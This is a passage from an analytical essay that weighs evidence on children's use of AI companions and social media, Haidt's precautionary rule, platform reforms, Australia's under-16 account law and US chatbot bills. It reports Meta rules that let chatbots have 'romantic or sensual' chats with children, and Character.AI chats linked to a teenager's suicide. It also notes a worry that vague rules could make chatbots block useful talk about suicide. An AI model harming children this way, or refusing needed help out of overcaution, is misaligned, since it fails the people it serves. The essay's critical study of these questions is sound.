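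The closest study is an experiment at Uppsala University, though it tested older children and a different behaviour. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues asked children aged six and eight 21 questions. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), each child could ask either a parent, reachable by smartphone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke through an iPad, and only the one they chose would answer. On questions about interpreting another person's behaviour, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, children turned to ChatGPT more often than to their parent.

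This result is surprising, since one might expect children to trust a machine on facts and their mother on people. It fits Haidt's view that children will readily take social guidance from AI. It doesn't show attachment, because a child who wants information isn't looking for comfort, and the novelty of a talking iPad in a laboratory may have influenced the children. A test of Haidt's idea about attachment would have to observe whom toddlers go to when they are frightened or hurt.

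Haidt also says that students with access to AI hand their critical thinking over to it, and that some young people now rely on ChatGPT to make personal decisions and draft their messages. He told the TED audience that "massive cognitive offloading and learning loss" were already visible. The Common Sense survey gives this modest support. Of the children who used AI for homework, 16 percent had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, rising to 28 percent among those who used it daily. However, children who struggled to concentrate on schoolwork were also more likely to use AI for it every week (56 percent, against 45 percent of the others), so some of the difficulty probably existed before they used AI.

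### Do chatbots make children lonelier?

In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense says lonely children may go to AI for support, or relying on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping.

A third problem with this comparison is that "AI" included Google's search summaries and the writing assistant Grammarly, so a child could count as a daily user without ever talking to a chatbot. Teenagers are also more likely than preteens to use AI daily, so age may account for some of the gap.

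The Jed Foundation's comparison is more relevant because it distinguishes between uses of AI. Students who turned to AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. That history may well predate their use of chatbots. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux says preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both happen.

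The study Haidt's essay relies on most also doesn't establish that AI companions cause harm. Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and found that people who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being. The association was concentrated among users who had few offline relationships, used the app intensively and disclosed a lot about themselves. This pattern could arise because companions harm isolated people, or because isolated, unhappy people are the ones who confide in a chatbot for hours.

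Random assignment can separate the two, but only for the factors researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, so this is another correlation. The researchers did assign the kind of conversation, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones.

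Companions may also reduce loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did. The participants were also adults, and a companion could relieve loneliness on the day but still do harm over a year. Three Cornell researchers whose argument Nonalgorithmic summarises think any harm will be gradual. Each chat might be harmless, but after months of them a child may have stopped turning to friends and family. Safeguards that check one conversation at a time would miss this, which is close to Haidt's point about content moderation.

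Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026) was still calling for basic research on the subject in August 2026.

### Meta's rules and Character.AI

The evidence about what companies have allowed is much firmer. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that explicitly permitted its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to After Babel, the document's examples of acceptable replies included one praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

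Meta had written the permission into its own standards, so this can't be blamed on a failed filter. The document supports Haidt's claim that these companies haven't earned parents' trust, but it can't show how many children received such messages. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 17 percent of children who used chatbots said one had told or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult. "Wasn't OK" could cover anything from a swear word to sexual role-play.

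Character.AI faced lawsuits from families who linked its chatbots to the deaths of teenagers, including a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after a romantic relationship with one of its characters. According to a presentation by Robb, the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several of the families.

A lawsuit contains one side's account of why someone died, and suicide usually has several causes. A settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot is safe. The cases do provide records of particular conversations, which can show that a chatbot responded badly to a child in danger. That is reason enough to demand better safeguards. To learn whether companions raise the overall risk of suicide, researchers would have to compare teenagers who use them with similar teenagers who don't.

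### Who should have to prove what

While the evidence is this thin, Haidt wants to treat technologies that radically alter childhood as harmful until someone shows they are safe. He wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof, as makers of other potentially dangerous products do. He argues that scientific agreement about harm can take decades, and by then the children in question have grown up.

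The record on social media supports Haidt's point about the delay, but it also shows a weakness in his rule. Even the large meta-analysis by Teague and colleagues couldn't establish whether digital media caused the problems associated with it. If that much research can't establish either harm or safety, a companion company held to the same standard might never pass. Haidt asks for "years of testing" before anyone offers AI therapists to children, but he doesn't say what result would be good enough, so his rule amounts to an indefinite ban.

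Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, compares Haidt's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little and wrongly disbelieving could mean losing everything. The wager works only if caution has almost no downside, and Masnick argues that restricting young people's access to technology has real downsides. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies a similar objection to chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children don't lose access to tools that help them.

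HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* reports that 92.7 percent of young users in the earlier survey of mental health advice found the advice somewhat or very helpful. This is weak evidence of benefit, since users would rate flattering advice highly too. The finding that 63.3 percent had told nobody about their chatbot use is harder to interpret. Some may have skipped a conversation with a parent because the chatbot was easier. Others might not have talked to anyone even without a chatbot.

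Haidt acknowledges that chatbots reduced loneliness in several short-term studies and, in a few, depressive symptoms or suicidal thoughts. But he says these studies usually compare AI with watching YouTube or being alone, not with human company, and that most tested therapy-style or task-focused chatbots rather than the immersive companions many minors use. None of the studies showed lasting effects.

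The second and third points are good, but the first is not quite right. De Freitas and colleagues did include a human comparison, and found that the companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, although one session in an experiment is very different from a friendship. Human company is also the right comparison only for a child who can get it. For a child who would otherwise spend the evening alone with YouTube, the studies Haidt discounts made the relevant comparison.

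Haidt's rule also needs to define which AI products it covers. Banning only companion apps would leave ChatGPT, which children in the 2026 survey named most often as the AI they used most. Haidt's own wording is broader, since he would give children nothing that conveys that it understands or cares about them. That would rule out almost any chatbot that replies sympathetically to a worried teenager.

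The case for precaution is strongest for toys. A talking bear gives a toddler little that an ordinary bear and a parent can't, and if Haidt is right about attachment, the damage would be hard to undo. The case is weakest for a 17-year-old who asks a general chatbot about her anxiety, because there is some evidence that this brings short-term relief, and refusing her an answer could do harm.

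## The five reforms and what became of them

The five reforms in the 2023 essay were milder than the rule Haidt now wants for chatbots. Haidt and Schmidt looked for ideas that would suit Americans wary of censorship and centralised bureaucracy, and they designed most of the reforms to help people judge whom and what to trust online.

While writing the essay, Haidt consulted Ravi Iyer, a longtime research collaborator who had spent more than four years at Meta trying to make its products less harmful. A month after publication, Haidt ran Iyer's reply, *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, on After Babel. Iyer accepts all four threats but wants to change four of the five reforms. In his introduction to the reply, Haidt concedes that he hadn't fully used Iyer's suggestions and should have.

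### Checking who is behind an account

Haidt and Schmidt want large social media platforms to verify who their users are, much as "know your customer" laws oblige banks to verify their clients. They cite Uber and eBay as examples. An Uber passenger doesn't know the driver's surname, but the company knows who both of them are and can punish bad conduct. People could still post under pseudonyms. Platforms would also authenticate bots and mark them clearly, and users could choose to deal only with verified humans.

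Iyer interprets the same examples differently. He thinks an Uber driver behaves well because a high rating is worth money, whether or not the company can trace him. Plenty of people behave badly online under their own names because it gets them attention. Iyer would require accounts to earn a community's trust before their posts can reach many people, and would reduce their reach when other users mark them down. He cites a leaked Facebook document showing that a small set of users wrote nearly half of all uncivil comments. Facebook had no effective downvote, so people who argued with these users only made them more visible.

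This scheme needs no identity documents, but AI makes its main weakness worse. Iyer praised Reddit's voting system, and one of his readers pointed out that anyone with a bad reputation on Reddit can open a new account for free. Software can open thousands of accounts and have them vote for one another. Reputation restrains only people who can't easily replace it, so even Iyer's system probably needs some check that each account belongs to a different person.

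Authentication also creates a privacy risk, because a pseudonym hides a user from other users but not from the platform or from a government that can force the platform to hand over names. When Haidt announced the proposals, an After Babel reader objected that authentication would endanger whistleblowers, and Iyer raised the importance of anonymity in authoritarian countries. A record of who runs every account is an awkward proposal for Haidt and Schmidt to make, since the fourth threat they describe is that AI will strengthen authoritarian regimes.

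US federal law doesn't require platforms to authenticate their users, but some laws elsewhere address undisclosed bots. Since 2019 California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead someone into a purchase or a vote, and the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Neither law gives platforms a way to find bots whose owners don't disclose them.

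Age limits may bring in part of this reform indirectly, because a platform can't tell which users are under 16 without checking everyone. Gioino (2026), in *Lawmakers say they’re protecting kids*, describes the result as a creeping ID requirement for the whole internet. A well-designed check could confirm someone's age without recording their name, but whether platforms use one depends on how legislators write the rules.

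### Marking what AI made

Haidt and Schmidt write that people don't feel deceived by a cropped photograph, but do when someone has added a person who wasn't there, unless the change is labelled. Property sites already label rooms that they have filled with AI-generated furniture. Haidt and Schmidt wanted governments or platforms to require watermarks, signals that identify content as AI-made. They also wanted platforms to ban deepfakes of identifiable people in sexual or violent acts, even labelled ones.

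Iyer replied that people who intend to deceive won't mark their work, and that anyone can run an openly available model that adds no watermark. He prefers provenance records, which attach verifiable data to a file each time someone creates or edits it. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, Reuters and others were already developing such a system. A software engineer who commented on Haidt's newsletter wanted phones and cameras to sign every picture when they take it.

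Provenance records address the harm Haidt and Schmidt feared most, a general loss of trust, better than watermarks do. A newspaper can use a provenance record to show that its photograph is real, which it can't do by pointing to a missing watermark. That ability should become more valuable as fakes multiply, as it did for the readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung. But most genuine pictures still have no provenance record, including many that witnesses take on old phones, and a politician could use its absence to dismiss them as fake.

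The EU now requires both kinds of marking that Haidt and Schmidt described. Under the AI Act, companies that make image, audio and video generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties took effect in August 2026, though an amendment that summer gave companies with generators already on the market a few extra months. A machine-readable mark helps users only if the platform detects it and displays a label. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested whether major platforms label AI-made content by posting more than 500 AI-made images and videos. The platforms labelled only about 30 percent of them.

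Legislators have made the most progress on sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but victims must find the images first. Iyer had suggested that platforms accept sexual images only from registered performers, which would spare victims that search. The EU banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. Neither law prohibits the violent deepfakes that Haidt and Schmidt also wanted banned.

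### Opening the data

Haidt and Schmidt complained that nobody outside Instagram knows what teenagers are collectively seeing there or how a design change might affect their mental health. They wanted the United States to follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to share data. They favoured the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would require platforms to answer requests from researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

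Iyer most wants researchers to have the results of the companies' own experiments. Platforms constantly give a random set of users a modified version of the product and compare them with everyone else. Iyer writes that leaked experiments have shown that ranking health content by engagement spreads more misinformation, and that removing the incentive for comments and shares on political posts reduces reports of bullying. He thinks such results matter even more for AI systems, because engineers often don't know why a change had the effect it did and couldn't find out by reading the code.

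This is probably the most useful of Iyer's amendments. The dispute over teenage depression has lasted so long partly because the independent trials are short and their participants are adults. A platform could compare two versions of a feed across a million teenagers for a year. That experiment would still miss some of the effects that worry Haidt, because changing one girl's feed doesn't change her friends' feeds. The platform would also need to ask the teenagers how they felt, because clicks are a poor measure of depression.

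Congress has not passed the American bill. In the EU, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms since October 2025. Under the Commission's rules, this data can include the results of companies' product tests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The research must concern risks within the EU, so Americans will learn about their own teenagers from it only indirectly.

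### Liability for promotion and design

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed by a post can usually sue its author but not the platform. Haidt and Schmidt accept this principle, since no platform could defend a lawsuit over each of billions of posts, but they object to extending the protection to a platform's promotion of posts. Online services in 1996 were much like passive bulletin boards, whereas today's platforms boost some posts and bury others, often to sell advertising. A 2019 internal Facebook memo was titled "We are responsible for viral content".

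When the essay appeared, the Supreme Court was considering two cases brought by families of people killed in terrorist attacks. It decided both on 18 May 2023. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* the justices held unanimously that the platforms had not aided an attack by hosting Islamic State content and recommending it with the same algorithms they used for everything else. That ruling let the justices send *Gonzalez v. Google* back to a lower court without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Haidt and Schmidt had said Congress should update Section 230 if the Court left it alone, but Congress has not rewritten it.

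Iyer proposed holding platforms responsible for designs that encourage harm rather than for each harmful post, just as a builder is responsible for using flammable materials but not for every fire. With access to the companies' experiments, governments and others could write "building codes" so that companies would know in advance which practices to avoid. Iyer also thought shared codes would ease companies' fear of losing users to less scrupulous competitors.

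American courts have since moved toward Iyer's position. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor, K.G.M., and harming her. Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, calls the case the first social media addiction trial. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on how the companies designed their products, which helped them get past Section 230. That month a New Mexico jury also found against Meta in a case the state brought under its consumer-protection law over children's safety on Meta's platforms.

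These verdicts don't settle the argument between Haidt and Odgers, because a jury has to decide whether a product harmed a particular person, not whether it harms the average teenager. They also give companies less guidance than a code would, because a jury can find Meta negligent without specifying how an acceptable feed would work.

### Raising the age to 16

The American limit of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The bill Ed Markey originally introduced as a congressman would have stopped companies from collecting data from children under 16 without a parent's consent. Haidt and Schmidt write that e-commerce lobbyists and civil-liberties groups concerned about children's rights got the age lowered to 13. The final law also made companies liable only if they had "actual knowledge" that a user was under 13, so a platform could admit any child who entered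 an early enough birth year. Haidt and Schmidt wanted the age raised to 16 and companies held responsible for admitting underage users, as bars and casinos are. They argued that social media does the most damage in early puberty, at about 11 to 13 for girls and slightly later for boys.

Iyer proposed no change to this reform, which he understood as a parental consent rule. Adolescents aged 13 to 15 could still open an account if a parent agreed, and could watch educational videos on YouTube without an account. He hoped that requiring consent would start conversations at home and leave fewer classmates on social media, which would reduce the pressure to join.

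Australia adopted a stricter version, with no exception for parental consent. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a platform at A$49.5 million, while EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) puts it at A$109.2 million, citing the regulator's guidance.

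The regulator, eSafety (2026), surveyed children just before the law began and again about three months later. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share using any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Fewer children felt they were missing out by not having social media (36.3 percent, down from 43.3). Parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds had become less aware of what their children did on social media, which suggests that some use now took place without their knowledge.

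A smaller study by the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, had similar results. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use was steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If use would otherwise have risen in the younger groups too, the law had a somewhat larger effect than the raw figures suggest.

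The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that around half of the teenagers still using the apps said the platforms had never checked their age. That doesn't by itself prove an offence, because eSafety has to show that a company failed to take steps that were reasonable given their cost and effectiveness. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) makes no finding on whether any platform complied. In August a Senate committee backed larger penalties and stronger powers for the regulator (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

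### Is Australia's law working?

In After Babel's *Australia’s Social Media Policy Is Succeeding*, Haidt, Iyer and Rausch say they think critics are measuring the wrong thing, because the law restricts accounts and leaves children free to look at content. They found five studies of its early effects. The two that measured any use found drops of 9 and 27 percent. An eSafety survey found that account ownership dropped by 30 to 36 percent for Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, found that 39 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds who previously had accounts no longer had any.

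Iyer and Haidt had drawn this distinction before the law took effect, so it wasn't invented to rescue a disappointing result. In the headline of a post on After Babel that September, they explained that the policy delays account creation, not access to content. The distinction also makes sense for what Haidt and Rausch call direct harms, because a stranger can't easily send a sexual message to a child who has no account.

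It works less well for the rest of Haidt's case. If hours of scrolling cause depression, a child who scrolls on a friend's account has gained little. If the main problem is that no teenager can quit unless the others do, the law has to get most of them off social media together, and after three months four in five were still on it. The drop in children who felt left out is a small but encouraging sign on that point.

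Haidt and his co-authors cite 4.7 million deleted accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children in Australia, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone removed 1,536,000 in the first year. Neither figure subtracts the accounts children opened afterwards.

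*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots. Closing accounts had not noticeably pushed children toward AI companions, but so many were still on social media that this was a weak test. eSafety says it is too early to tell whether the law is achieving its aims, and its evaluation will run for two years.

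Some critics would object even if the law worked perfectly. *We are giving Big Tech what they want* argues that bans treat children as mainly responsible for their own difficulties and so justify taking away their rights, including the right to political speech. Australia's High Court heard two challenges on similar grounds in November 2026, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, and the other from Reddit. The description of children as culprits fits this law poorly, since only companies can be fined, but the law does restrict the political speech of a 15-year-old who wants to argue with strangers about an election.

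Other governments haven't waited for the results. Britain is preparing to restrict accounts for under-16s, according to Ofcom's *UK and Australia join forces to better protect citizens online* (2026). In November 2025 the European Parliament voted for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI assistants, though children could use them from 13 with a parent's consent. Techdirt's *When The Internet Grew Up* notes that the resolution isn't binding.

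That resolution is close to what Iyer had in mind in 2023, but Haidt's circle has since moved away from it. By July 2026 Iyer was defending an Australian law that gives parents no power to consent, and in November After Babel published a case against consent rules. Bernstein gives practical reasons for distrusting them: children routinely get around parental controls, companies have little incentive to enforce them, and consent is hard to verify online. Haidt's argument about collective harm is another reason. Under a consent rule each family decides separately, and a parent whose daughter's friends are all on Instagram will find it hard to refuse.

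### From social media to chatbots

American legislators have been writing similar rules for chatbots. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots as of August 2026, along with several in Congress. These were the main measures and their status that month:

| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal) | Bars under-18s from AI companions and requires age verification | Passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026 |
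| KIDS Act (federal) | Combines several child-safety bills, including rules for chatbots | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Gives parents time limits and privacy settings, and bans targeted advertising | Introduced in April 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (federal) | Relies on users to report their age, with protective settings for minors | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SB 243 (California) | Requires a protocol for suicidal users and reminds minors to take a break every three hours | Law |
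| AB 1064 (California) | Would have barred under-18s from companion chatbots | Vetoed by the governor |

Bernstein compares the strictest of these to product recalls and argues that opponents misunderstand them when they call them bans. In a recall, a manufacturer takes an unsafe car or drug off the market until it fixes the fault. Most recalls are voluntary, but companies test more carefully because regulators can order one. Today, a company that makes its AI companion less absorbing loses users to rivals that don't, and a recall power would hold all of them to the same minimum standard. On this view, a law with a parental-consent exception isn't a recall, because some children could still use the product.

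Bernstein would eventually require AI companions to be approved before launch, as medicines are. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose, but she wants them to look at its actual effects on health. A company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

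The comparison is helpful, but a recall normally involves an identifiable fault and a way to check the repair, such as a brake test. There is no agreed test for whether a chatbot displaces friendships, so Bernstein's third condition has the same problem as Haidt's burden of proof. The bills restrict bots that simulate companionship, so a company could still return to the market by removing that feature and offering children a plainer chatbot.

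Ambrose thinks the whole approach borrows from social media rules that were already flawed. Many of the bills fail to separate companion chatbots from general ones. The original CHAT Act would have covered ChatGPT and even Siri, although its sponsor meant it for companions. Checking ages would burden every adult user. Bans on flattery are hard to apply because people disagree about what is sycophantic and what is polite, and a vague duty to prevent harm might lead companies to block useful conversations about suicide or sexuality. Instead of universal age checks, she proposes a "child flag", a device setting that a parent switches on once for a child and that apps with age-restricted content must follow.

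A child flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, and the children most at risk may not have such parents. But Ambrose is right that chatbots differ from social media. A child loses no friends by giving up a chatbot, so parents can refuse a companion app without waiting for other families to do the same. This supports her position, because the collective argument against consent rules hardly applies. Bernstein's practical objections still apply, since a child who can get around a parental control on Instagram can presumably get around one on a chatbot.
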